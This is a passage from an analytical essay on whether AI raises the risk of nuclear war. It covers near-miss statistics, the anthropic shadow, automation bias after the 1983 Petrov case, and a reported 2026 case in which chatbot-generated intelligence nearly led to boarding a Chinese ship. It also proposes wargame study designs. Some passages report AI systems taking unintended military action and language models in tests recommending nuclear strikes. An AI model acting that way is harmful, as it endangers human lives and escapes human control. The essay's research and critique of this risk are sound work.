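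A longer list of incidents reduces the upper limit on the risk per incident. If all 49 of Tertrais's crises and incidents were comparable, that limit would be 5.9 per cent. But a longer list also means that incidents happen more often, so the yearly risk hardly changes. Thirteen incidents in 81 years, at up to 21 per cent each, give a yearly risk of up to 3.3 per cent. Forty-nine at up to 5.9 per cent give 3.6 per cent, which is also the limit implied by 81 years without nuclear use. Counting near misses therefore adds almost no information beyond the absence of nuclear use in those years. To learn more, a researcher has to estimate how close each incident came to nuclear use, which Sagan and Tertrais disagree about.

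### If only survivors can count

The 21 per cent limit assumes that somebody could have observed a different result. If a war arising from any of the 13 incidents would have killed everyone, anyone who later counted the incidents would find that none had led to war, whether the risk in each was 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Because that result would be certain, it seems to put no limit on the risk. This would be an extreme case of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that ended well enough for someone to record them.

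Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made this argument about natural disasters in 2010. They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could be alive to observe. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, reconstructs their main example. In each period there is a 50 per cent chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 such periods, 50 pass without an eruption and 5 include one that people survive. Survivors therefore find eruptions in 5 of every 55 periods, or 9 per cent, when the true rate is 5.5 times as high. If an event has probability *p* and people survive it with probability *q*, the rate that survivors observe is

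*pq* / (1 − *p* + *pq*)

When *q* is zero, they always observe zero. For events that would certainly end humanity, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Thomas replies that this leaves out the evidence that anyone is alive. If each of the 13 incidents had carried a 50 per cent risk of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would have been 1 in 8,192. At 1 per cent each, it would have been 88 per cent. Survival is therefore about 7,200 times as probable at the lower risk. Once people know that they have survived, they learn nothing new from the absence of a fatal war in their records, but their survival is already strong evidence for the lower risk.

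Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and whose life never depended on how it went. The Martian would take Earth's long survival as a sign of low risk. A person on Earth knows the same facts, so Thomas thinks that person should draw the same conclusion.

Survivorship bias depends on how a researcher chooses the sample. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none has died of a heart attack. But if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas argues that it is a mistake to assume humanity is like the first group.

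This reply is persuasive but does not end the dispute. Thomas concedes that the analysis rests on a contested view about how to assign probabilities before knowing which observer one is. Someone who takes the existence of observers as given from the start can still argue that survival is no evidence.

The answer matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave observers. A torpedo fired at an American ship might not have led to anything further. Some researchers cited by Lewis and colleagues think that smoke from a limited nuclear war could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Even then, most of humanity would survive. The table shows how the limit from 13 incidents changes if the anthropic argument is accepted in full.

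| Chance that a war leaves people who keep the record | Highest chance of war per incident |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 0 | no limit |

The first column concerns people who would still be compiling lists of near misses, not just people who would be alive. Survivors of a large war might have more urgent work, but the chance that anyone would still be compiling these lists would have to be well below 90 per cent before the correction made much difference.

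### The alarms missing from the record

Secrecy distorts the evidence more than the anthropic shadow does. None of the 13 incidents involves China, France or North Korea, and Lewis and colleagues warn readers not to take a lack of known incidents as a sign of safety. They say their list could be complete or could include only a small share of the incidents that happened. Britain and the United States release more information than other nuclear states, which can make them look more accident-prone. Even they release it slowly. The public did not learn until 2012 about another American false alert, on 28 May 1980.

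If governments are concealing serious incidents, near misses are more common than the lists suggest. But the lists also leave out thousands of minor alarms, so the average alarm is much less dangerous than the famous ones. Researchers would need a count of all alarms to work out what share became serious, and often nobody kept one. Before June 1980, NORAD did not record how often its own computers and communications equipment sent false information. Its spokesmen thought this might happen two or three times a year. Podvig writes that false alarms happened all the time, but gives no number for the Soviet system.

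### From Petrov to AI

Horowitz and many others cite the 1983 near miss, in which a person overruled a faulty machine, to argue that AI will either replace that person or make the next one too trusting. The case does show that a warning computer can give a false warning with high confidence and that an officer can notice the error.

Nuclear near misses don't show that people are generally the safer part of the system. The GAO reported in 1981 that test data had accidentally entered the live warning system in 1979, and its later testimony blamed lax test procedures. If so, people made the mistake and radars supplied the evidence that exposed it. On B-59, one person's calm averted a danger created by another person's anger, and no computer was involved.

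On the same day in 1962, American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to escort a spy plane that had strayed over Soviet territory. Each pilot could have fired a missile by pushing a few buttons. A simple electronic lock would have made that flight safer. Together, these cases support having a second, independent check on any warning or launch, whether by a person or a machine.

In June 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command could compare NORAD's messages with data that came directly from the sensors, and the two did not match. An AI program designed to look for such mismatches might find one in seconds, but a program that combined every source into a single probability of attack might hide it.

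It also matters how convincing the errors are. In 1980, the numbers kept changing at random, which looked wrong to everyone. The 1979 alarm came from a simulation, and *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says it had the unmistakable signs of an all-out attack. AI warning software trained on simulated attacks might produce false alarms more like the one in 1979.

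The officers' good record is also weaker evidence of judgement than it seems. All 147 possible threats in the American figures turned out to be harmless, so an officer who dismissed every one without looking would have been right every time. Petrov's reasoning would have failed if the United States had fired five missiles. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar worry when they asked whether crews busy tracing stray data could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. There is no historical evidence on this, because the crews have never faced a real attack.

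Applying the 1983 case to AI requires knowing how many false alarms the new system produces and how often people accept them. Suppose the old system produces 100 serious false alarms in some period and officers accept 1 in 1,000, for an average of 0.1 accepted alarms. If AI cuts the alarms to 10 but officers trust it more and accept 1 in 100, the average is still 0.1. If they accept 1 in 20, it rises to 0.5. The experiments on automation bias give some idea of how often people follow bad advice, but not of how often trained crews would do so with several sensors to consult. Nobody has published the number of false alarms an AI warning system would produce.

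The researcher would also need to know what a government does after its officers accept a false warning. If Podvig is right about Soviet plans, an officer who trusted the computer in 1983 would have caused an alert, but the missiles would have stayed in their silos unless nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. The same mistake would be far more dangerous in a state prepared to launch on warning.

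## Does the research overstate the risk?

Some specialists think that writers on AI and nuclear war exaggerate the danger. They tend to mix three complaints: that the routes from AI to nuclear war are implausible, that the evidence is too weak to justify the confidence people express, and that funders and publishers reward alarm. Evidence for one complaint is not evidence for the others. A route to war can be plausible even if most studies of it are poor, and a researcher with a financial reason to exaggerate may still be right.

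### Six ways to start a war

In 2025 four RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. RAND's summary lists the six:

- AI gives a state such a large military or economic advantage that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
- A state attacks to stop a rival from gaining an advantage of this kind.
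- AI lowers the human and material costs of war, so leaders are readier to start one.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders turn to aggression abroad to deflect anger at home.
- An AI system takes military action that nobody intended.
- Software gives leaders incorrect or very hawkish advice.

Burdette and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly. They argue that leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, that nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and that institutions and human oversight limit the damage from mistakes.

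These reasons apply to some of the routes more than others. Fear of nuclear retaliation should stop most leaders from starting a war for profit or distraction. It does much less to prevent an accident, because deterrence only affects deliberate choices. It could even encourage a preventive attack, if a government expects its rival's AI to make its own nuclear forces useless in a few years.

Johnson draws on an older objection, the stability–instability paradox, which holds that nuclear weapons can deter nuclear war and still make smaller wars more likely. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought they might cause a "spate of smaller wars", and Robert Jervis warned against taking their stabilising effect for granted. Every small war between nuclear powers is another chance for an accident or bad advice to cause escalation.

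Burdette and colleagues also ask what would *start* a war, but many claims about nuclear escalation are about a crisis or war that has already begun. Someone can agree that AI won't cause a war over Taiwan and still think it would make such a war more likely to turn nuclear.

### Would anyone let a machine decide?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to give a machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons. It says political leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. Armed forces would also gain little, because they need AI to find small moving targets in a conventional war, while nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. The essay cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests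 for proposals issued by China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for wargames, finding none in 9,000 means that such projects probably make up less than one in 3,000 published requests. But an army that wanted to automate its nuclear command probably wouldn't advertise for a contractor, so this is weak evidence about what China is doing. The argument from leaders' pride is better. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, the nearest to an exception, passed launch authority to an officer, not a computer.

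However, most of the routes to escalation that worry researchers leave the final decision to a person. The 2025 SIPRI paper by Chernavskikh and Palayer, for instance, is about military AI outside the nuclear forces. The AI Frontiers essay is sceptical about automated launch, but it accepts that AI can raise the risk in other ways, by fuelling an arms race, causing misperception and enabling weapons that leave leaders less time to decide.

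### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

An incident in spring 2026 shows how an AI error can reach commanders even if no leader has agreed to trust a machine. During the war with Iran, an American intelligence report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

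*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what CNN's sources said happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft had taken off and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

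*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites four anonymous sources and reports that US Central Command did not immediately comment. If the account is accurate, it is good evidence that bad AI output can distort military decisions. It also exposes a gap in the argument that leaders would never blindly follow a machine, because the intelligence report looked like any other and the officers who acted on it may not have known that AI had produced it.

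But people caught the error before anyone boarded the ship, as Burdette and colleagues would expect. Intelligence agencies also make such mistakes without AI. In 1993 American officials accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found none, and the dispute ended without fighting.

To show that AI has made these errors more common, researchers would have to count them with and without it. Even if AI makes each report more reliable, commanders could receive more false reports because analysts write more of them. Suppose analysts without AI make one serious mistake in 1,000 reports. If AI halves their error rate but lets them write five times as many reports, they will make 2.5 serious mistakes on average.

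### Which states would take the risk

In Horowitz's theory, the worried and the sceptical could both be right, at different times. When a technology is new, people may trust it more than it deserves. After disappointments they may trust it too little, even though it has improved. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest in the first period, when officers might accept a machine's false warning. In the second, they might ignore software that could have helped them recognise a false alarm.

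A state's willingness to use AI dangerously should depend mainly on its second-strike capability. A government that is confident its forces would survive an attack has little reason to accept a fast but unreliable machine. Governments with less confidence, such as North Korea's and perhaps Pakistan's, might be more tempted. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons could also fit this theory, because Russia thinks its conventional forces are weaker than America's. Autocrats may also want robots so that they can rely less on soldiers who might turn against them.

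This prediction about who will automate is sensible but only partly reassuring, because one careless state could start a nuclear war. AI could also destroy the confidence the theory relies on. A government that feels secure today may feel less secure if it starts to believe that a rival's software can find its submarines. Horowitz doubts that software will make the oceans transparent, but when discussing the speed of war, he also remarks that perception influences states more than reality does.

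Even a government with no fears for its own missiles might want to automate its nuclear threats to win a crisis. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that an automated threat could make an opponent somewhat more likely to back down.

Horowitz also argues that armed forces want their systems to work and test them strictly. This must reduce failures, but it doesn't prevent them all. In one of Horowitz's own examples, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, partly because of false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. Horowitz also cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid.

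In the 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist, who co-wrote RAND's 2018 workshop report, questions a different part of the case for concern. Geist argues that AI could help states deceive enemy sensors as well as interpret data from their own, so it might add to the fog of war. The workshops' "Subversionists" held a similar view.

Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar, is hard to place in either camp. In a 2025 article, Lin proposed a "commonsense approach" to the drawbacks and benefits of AI in nuclear matters. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warned that current systems could set off a war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information.

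### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

The complaint about unjustified confidence has the most support. Horowitz, who takes several of the dangers seriously, says there is no empirical evidence that could settle the dispute. Leo Keay writes in RUSI's essay that nuclear theory as a whole has long rested on "a thin empirical base" of a few crises, some theoretical models and limited wargames.

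Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, says the ship incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required the Americans to board the ship, China to respond with force, the fighting to become nuclear, and the nuclear war to kill everyone. CNN's sources describe only the preparations for boarding, although one of them said the report "almost started a war".

The Irregular Warfare Center, which the US Defense Department set up, writes that three rival powers are rapidly building AI into their nuclear systems. Public evidence doesn't justify a claim this definite even for the United States, where Scharre and Depp's account conflicts with that of the head of Strategic Command.

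Sceptics also go beyond their evidence. AI Frontiers states as fact that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, but supports this mostly with historical analogies, such as the railways of 1914. Its clearest example of shorter decision time is the hypersonic glide weapon, which can steer around sensors and, according to the essay, cut that time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. That may be true for a state that relies on ground radars, but a satellite can still detect the heat of the rocket that launches the weapon.

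The essay also accepts a New York Post headline that called AI models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. The headline was about Payne's games, which had no human players to compare the models with.

Keay's findings are more reassuring but need the same caution. In simulations with language models, nuclear first use tended to come when a side was about to lose a regional conventional war. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Keay reached similar conclusions about first use from tabletop exercises. But running a model hundreds of times can't add to the empirical evidence, because the model learned about nuclear war from the same few crises and theories.

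### Does alarm pay?

The AI Frontiers essay makes the charge about incentives most directly. It says that millions of dollars in grants have supported research on AI's tendency towards nuclear war, and names funders including the US Defense Department, Anthropic, the MacArthur Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. This shows that the subject attracts funding, but not that the funding changes what researchers find.

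Testing the charge requires knowing how many completed studies found a higher risk, a lower risk or no effect, and how often each kind was published and cited. AI Frontiers gives no such figures, and there seem to be none for this field. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the literature is biased or accurate. Suppose researchers complete 20 alarming studies and 20 reassuring ones, and journals publish 80 per cent of the alarming studies and 40 per cent of the reassuring ones. Readers will see 16 alarming studies and 8 reassuring ones. They would see the same two-to-one ratio if journals published every study and two thirds of them were alarming.

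Individual cases don't fit the simple claim that researchers are paid to raise alarm. RAND is on the essay's list of funders, but RAND researchers wrote *Six Ways*. The Bulletin published *Six Ways*, although it also runs the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic estimate of how close the world is to catastrophe. The clock moved to 85 seconds to midnight this year, partly because of AI. CSIS found no significant difference in most of its comparisons and published that result. The Pentagon is buying a great deal of AI, so it has a reason to welcome reassuring research.

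Maas, Matteucci and Cooke work in a field that studies global catastrophes, yet they concluded that swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause one soon. They define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions. Swarms are still too expensive and too hard to produce in sufficient numbers to compete with existing weapons of mass destruction. They think combining AI with nuclear weapons is considerably more dangerous. If they had only wanted to frighten people, they would have had no reason to play down the risk from swarms.

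These examples are as selective as the list of funders, so they can't show that the field is unbiased. The evidence that news coverage exaggerates is somewhat better, because readers can compare a headline with the study. Defense One's article about RAND's 2018 report, for instance, left out most of the report's doubts.

### Replies from the worried side

Weak evidence doesn't show whether the risk is high or low. Those who see a serious risk can fairly say this to anyone who finds the lack of data reassuring. But the same point applies to a writer who says AI makes nuclear war more likely and defends this by saying that nobody has shown otherwise, since a lack of disproof isn't evidence for the claim.

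They can also answer that governments may adopt AI under pressure, even against their better judgement. Stokes and three co-authors (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, place the problem within the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia. Futurism quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists as saying that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Futurism also reports that Jacquelyn Schneider fears the American commitment to human control could erode as rivals bring AI into their own command systems.

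Plenty of evidence shows such pressure outside NC3. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to create an "AI-first" force. CNN found that the military and the intelligence agencies still had no single standard for checking what AI produces. For launch decisions, however, the pressure is mostly a prediction, and some factors could weaken it. Maas and colleagues note that armed forces often struggle to adopt new technology, that early accidents can reduce their enthusiasm, and that states have restrained other weapons, such as blinding lasers.

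Another reply is that secrecy hides the worst cases, but it also hides occasions when software prevented a mistake. The ship incident supports the reply, since the public learned of it months later and only because people talked to reporters. Cases where software prevented a mistake may be even less likely to leak, because there is little to report when nobody tries to board a ship. Secrecy is therefore a reason to think the public record is incomplete, but it doesn't show that the missing cases are mostly bad. If someone treats every disclosed incident as a sign of danger and every quiet year as a sign of concealment, no record could change their mind.

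The last reply is that even a small probability of a vast harm can justify precautions. If a precaution reduces the yearly chance of a war that kills 10 million people by one in a million, it saves an average of ten lives a year. At about $13 million a life, close to the figure that US transport officials use, it is worth up to $130 million a year. That is a strong case for a cheap precaution, but not for one that costs more than this limit. However, the one-in-a-million figure is invented, and someone who chose a figure a thousand times larger could justify spending a thousand times as much.

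This reply proves too much if it considers only the harm that AI might do. Suppose a person thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that new warning software raises the yearly risk of war by one in a million, and a 40 per cent chance that it lowers the risk by two in a million. The expected change, in millionths, is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

By this reasoning, the person should favour the software even though they think it will probably do harm. A small chance of disaster is not enough to justify a ban, because rejecting the software also carries one. The argument better supports precautions that help whether AI is good or bad on balance, such as checking every missile warning against a second type of sensor or labelling intelligence reports that AI helped to write.

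### Facts and the burden of proof

Some of the dispute is about factual questions that could be answered. Engineers can test whether software can track a mobile launcher that uses decoys. Armed forces can count how many false reports reach commanders with and without AI, and check whether commanders know which reports AI helped to write. Governments already know how much automation they have put into their own nuclear systems, even if they won't disclose it.

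Even if the two sides agreed on all this, they would still disagree about the risk, because they start from different assumptions. Burdette and colleagues start with the restraints that have held so far and look for a reason to think AI would break them. Many of those who are worried start with the danger of putting an unproven technology close to nuclear weapons, and want whoever installs it to show that it is safe.

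Who should provide the evidence depends on the claim. Anyone who says that AI has raised the probability of nuclear war is making a claim about cause and effect, and should provide evidence for it. A government that wants to put a particular program into its warning system should show that the program is reliable, because the government can test it and outsiders can't. The lack of proof that AI makes nuclear war more likely doesn't excuse the government from doing those tests.

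## Designing studies that could prove a claim wrong

Anyone who claims that AI raises the probability of nuclear war should want evidence from studies that could have shown the claim to be wrong. Most existing wargames can't provide it because they lack a comparison group or have too few teams. The five steps below would fix both problems, and a hypothetical study of decision time then illustrates all five.

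### Step one: state a difference and the result that would count against it

A testable claim specifies the people, the comparison, the act and the size of the difference. One example is that teams expecting ten minutes between a missile warning and the last moment to respond will delegate launch authority at least 15 percentage points more often than teams expecting forty. Before the first game, the researcher also writes down what would refute the claim, such as a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference that falls entirely below 15 points. If the claim doesn't give a size, its supporters can answer any disappointing result by saying the effect is real but small.

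It also helps to set out what rival theories predict before analysing the results. Schneider and colleagues did this for three theories in their games, including what players should write in their plans if each theory were true. If fear of a vulnerable command system caused nuclear use, that reason should have appeared in some plans, but it appeared in none.

### Step two: choose an outcome common enough to measure

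In the tenser scenario of the International Crisis Wargame, 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons. Suppose a researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 18 per cent. The formula used earlier for the CSIS games gives

*h* = 2 arcsin √0.18 − 2 arcsin √0.09 = 0.267

*n* = 2 × (2.8 / *h*)² = 220

That is 220 teams in each of the two groups, or 2,200 players in total at five to a team. Schneider and colleagues took two years to run 115 teams. At that pace, 440 teams would take more than seven years.

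The next table repeats the calculation for more common outcomes. The 33 per cent figure for nuclear alerts comes from the wargame's milder scenario, and the 30 per cent figure for delegating launch authority is invented.

| Outcome | Without the treatment | With it | Teams per group | Players in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | 9% | 18% | 220 | 2,200 |
| Nuclear alert | 33% | 50% | 130 | 1,300 |
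| Delegating launch authority | 30% | 60% | 42 | 420 |
| Delegating launch authority | 30% | 45% | 162 | 1,620 |
| Delegating launch authority | 30% | 39% | 436 | 4,360 |

A doubling is much easier to detect when the outcome is common. But a rise of nine percentage points takes more teams to detect if it starts at 30 per cent than if it starts at 9 per cent, because chance variation is greatest near 50 per cent. A very common outcome also leaves little room for an increase, as in the tenser scenario, where 81 per cent of teams put their nuclear forces on alert.

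The outcome should also be a plausible step towards nuclear use. Delegation qualifies because it removes a person who could stop a mistaken launch, but more delegation in a game does not by itself show that war is more likely. Software can record other early steps. Letchford and colleagues describe how the online version of SIGNAL logs the cards that players prepare and then withdraw, so researchers could count the nuclear attacks that players considered and dropped.

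### Step three: vary one thing at a time, then cross the variations

Letchford and colleagues recommend changing only one variable between groups. The published comparison from SIGNAL added two weapons at once, so if nuclear use had risen, nobody could have told which one caused the rise.

The same mistake is easy to make in games about AI. A briefing about a new AI warning system may at once shorten the deadline, replace a human source with a machine and make it harder to tell who attacked. A *factorial design* varies these three features separately by running every combination. With two versions of each feature there are eight combinations, so a study with 440 teams would assign 55 to each. Every comparison still uses all 440 teams, because half have the short deadline, half hear the warning from an AI, and half don't know who attacked. Three separate experiments of the same power would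 need 1,320 teams. Lamparth and colleagues used a smaller factorial design to vary an AI weapon's accuracy and its crew's training.

The design is less efficient for testing whether two features reinforce each other. Suppose the short deadline adds nine points to nuclear use after a human warning and eighteen after an AI warning. Detecting the nine-point difference between those effects would take roughly four times as many teams as detecting a single nine-point effect, or about 1,760. Many claims about AI involve this kind of reinforcement, including the claim that haste is more dangerous when the warning comes from an AI.

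Sample size also limits how many features of a scenario a study can vary. Schneider and colleagues wanted to see what happens when one state is stronger than the other, but had too few teams to add this as a treatment. They instead asked players in a survey how their plans would have changed, which is weaker evidence because those players never faced the situation.

### Step four: register the analysis, count teams and publish null results

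The registered plan should name one main outcome, the statistical test, the number of teams and the rules for excluding games. Exclusion rules can bias the result. SIGNAL's designers, for example, dropped games that did not last three rounds. If players tended to quit after a nuclear attack, that rule would remove the games the study was about. Choosing the rule in advance at least stops researchers from picking it for its effect on the result.

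The sample size should be the number of teams, not the number of players. Whoever judges whether a written plan delegates launch authority should not know which briefing the team received.

Researchers should also commit to publishing the result if they find no effect. Some journals help by accepting a study based on its design, before anyone collects the data. A null result is informative only if the study was large enough. With 220 teams in each group and 9 per cent nuclear use in both, the confidence interval for the difference would run about five points either way, which would rule out a doubling. With 28 teams in each group, it would run about 15 points either way.

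### Step five: check lay players against officials

Researchers won't recruit 2,200 officials, so a realistic plan is to run the main study with students or other adults and repeat it with a smaller number of experienced professionals like those CSIS recruited. Comparing the results would test whether the treatment has a similar *effect* on both groups.

Even this check would need 300 officials to form 60 teams, 30 with each deadline, and the estimated effect on delegation would still be uncertain by about 24 points either way. That could show that officials react in the opposite way to students, but little else. Researchers could instead put one official in charge of each team and fill the other seats with lay players. This would require only 60 officials, although the lay players might defer to them more than a real cabinet would.

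### A complete study of shortened decision time

The study tests the claim from step one. Teams of five act as the cabinet of an invented country that is fighting a conventional war against a nuclear-armed neighbour. The researchers randomly assign each team to one of four groups. Half the teams learn that they would have 10 minutes to decide after a missile warning, and the other half learn that they would have 40. Within each half, some teams get their warnings from an AI program and the others get them from human analysts with the same record of accuracy.

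Each team expects to have either 10 or 40 minutes to respond to a warning. Every team first gets 30 minutes to write standing orders on who may launch nuclear weapons and when. Any difference between the orders of the 10-minute and 40-minute teams must come from how much time they *expect* to have. Then every team receives an identically worded warning that ten missiles may be on the way, and a wall clock counts down from 10 or 40 minutes. The team can wait, ask for confirmation, raise the alert, delegate or launch.

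No new information arrives during the countdown, so the teams differ only in how long they can think. Real leaders would also use the time to learn more, as officers did in 1979 when they checked the radars, so the study would understate the value of time. A second version could deliver a radar report after 20 minutes, in time for only half the teams to use it.

The main outcome is whether a team's standing orders allow a machine, or anyone below the head of state, to launch. The researchers also record what each team does after the warning, but as a secondary outcome, because launches will probably be rare. If 30 per cent of the 40-minute teams delegate, the study needs 324 teams (81 in each group) to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 45 per cent. A pilot with about 40 teams would show whether 30 per cent is realistic.

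| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| 45% of 10-minute teams delegate, against 30% of 40-minute teams | Expecting less time makes teams like these loosen control |
| 30% in both | The claim fails for teams like these, though a rise of less than 10 points remains possible |
| 37% against 30% | Undecided, since the interval runs from about −3 to +17 points |
| Fewer 10-minute teams delegate | Expecting less time may make people more careful |
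| More teams delegate with AI warnings, whatever the deadline | The source of the warning matters, and haste may not |
| The deadline matters only with AI warnings | A hint, because the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 30 points between the two effects |

If the deadline truly makes no difference, the study has about an 84 per cent chance of ruling out a 15-point rise. Believers and sceptics would therefore both run a real risk of being proved wrong.

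*Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a "trilemma" between realism, players' engagement and analytical use, and places the one-sided International Crisis Wargame at the analytical end. This study would belong there too. Because it is also one-sided, it can't show two hurried governments provoking each other. It also can't show whether AI shortens decision time. Engineers would have to measure that by timing a warning system with and without the software.

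### Four kinds of evidence to add

Short-range forecasts can help test a claim if the two sides predict different things. Suppose people who fear haste see a 40 per cent chance that some nuclear-armed state will announce by 2029 that it has given field commanders advance permission to launch, and sceptics see a 10 per cent chance. An announcement would be evidence for the first group by 4 to 1, and the lack of one by then would be evidence for the sceptics by 1.5 to 1. One such forecast settles little, but twenty might settle more, provided they don't all depend on the same event.

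Researchers who disagree can also run a study together. They agree on the design, write down what each side expects and what would change its mind, and have a third party collect the data, so neither side can later call the test unfair. This approach would suit the dispute over whether goals or training make language models escalate in wargames, since all sides could predict the result of the same few hundred games.

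Governments' records of their own exercises are a third kind of evidence. Governments could keep the scenarios secret and still disclose how many exercises reached a nuclear decision, how long the players had to decide, and whether the script forced the outcome. Knowing whether the outcome was scripted would have prevented much confusion about exercises such as Able Archer.

The fourth is to test real decision aids for false alarms. Under the 3/*n* rule, it takes 30 years of operation without a false alarm to show that a warning program raises fewer than one every ten years. That is too long to wait, but engineers could replay 30 years of stored sensor data that the program has never seen. They would also have to add simulated attacks, because a program that never raises an alarm would pass the replay test.

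Studies need to test the crews as well as the software. Rautenbach cites largely unverified testimony that Israeli officers spent as little as 20 seconds checking a target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. If crews have 20 seconds in practice, a test that gives them five minutes will make them look more careful than they are.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In an August 2025 commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, Rautenbach called for governments and funders to pay for more experimental wargames on AI that advises decision-makers. Rautenbach thinks policy debate focuses too much on implausible fully autonomous systems and neglects subtler changes, such as in how confident a prediction sounds or how quickly it arrives. A factorial game can vary these features. But the commentary gives no sample sizes, and the calculation in step two suggests that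 a programme of a few dozen games would be too small to learn much about nuclear use.

League and Dawson proposed three studies of language models in September 2026. The first would use one fixed version of a model and one scenario, and vary whether the model gets a goal and whether it picks moves from a menu. With 300 games, it could reliably detect a rise in nuclear use from 50 to 66 per cent. It could show whether goals matter, but not whether training does, because the model's training would not vary. The second study would start from historical crises and change more and more details, to find how much must change before a model stops repeating history. The third would repeat the work across many models.

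They admit that calibrating the models is the main difficulty, because there is no nuclear war to compare them with. They suggest comparing the models with mathematically optimal play, historical cases and human players. Each comparison tests something useful, but a model could match human players in a game and still behave differently from leaders in a war.

AI can also assist games between people, for example by drafting scenarios or ruling on moves. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, examined the use of language models in open-ended wargames. In 2026 Matlin and Mark Riedl demanded that games assisted by such models have an auditable safety case before they inform policy.

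A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists the parts of a safety case as objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) reports that British regulators require such cases in defence, nuclear power and rail, and applies the idea to models that inform pandemic policy.

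For a wargame with an AI umpire, the objective might be that the umpire changes the rate of nuclear use by less than five percentage points. Researchers could test this by giving the same recorded moves to AI and human umpires. The scope would have to be narrow. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether a nuclear-armed country should strike a defenceless opponent. When an English prompt told the model to reason in Japanese, the launch rate fell from 93 to 37 per cent. Five models showed no such effect, but they recommended launching in nearly every condition. A safety case that covers games in English may therefore not apply to the same game in Japanese.

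Requiring a safety case for an AI umpire is reasonable, though a safety case can give false assurance if nobody competent reviews it. It would also be odd to require one while accepting rulings from untested human umpires.

### Cost, access, secrecy and ethics

The Institute for Security and Technology offered its survey respondents $150 each. At that rate, paying the 1,620 players in the decision-time study would cost $243,000, excluding staff. A defence ministry about to buy a warning system could easily afford that, though it is a lot for a university department.

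League and Dawson want their programme to include senior leaders and classified information, which few institutions can offer even with enough funding. Classified games also need models that run on the researchers' own computers. This stops a vendor from updating a model during a study, but it may rule out the newest models, which could be the ones that decision-makers use.

ARI, a US advocacy group, has proposed a Pentagon centre for crisis simulation under a "Wargaming Czar", with compulsory data submission and an annual report on lessons learned. The centre could collect null results that are now held in separate offices. But the report would be for military and policy leaders, so outsiders might never see it. One compromise is to run an unclassified version of each game alongside the secret one and publish whether the two gave similar results.

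University ethics boards approved the games by Lamparth and colleagues and parts of the International Crisis Wargame. These boards will want researchers to tell players afterwards if a person wrote advice that players were told came from an AI. Tests of real warning crews raise a more serious concern because they could repeat the 1979 alarm, so anyone who feeds false warnings to a crew must use equipment with no connection to the working system. Results can also do harm, since a finding that automated threats make opponents back down is useful to a government that wants to make such threats.

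### What no feasible study can test

Researchers cannot determine the absolute probability of nuclear war, even with better wargames. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concluded that past cases provide little direct evidence for estimating it.

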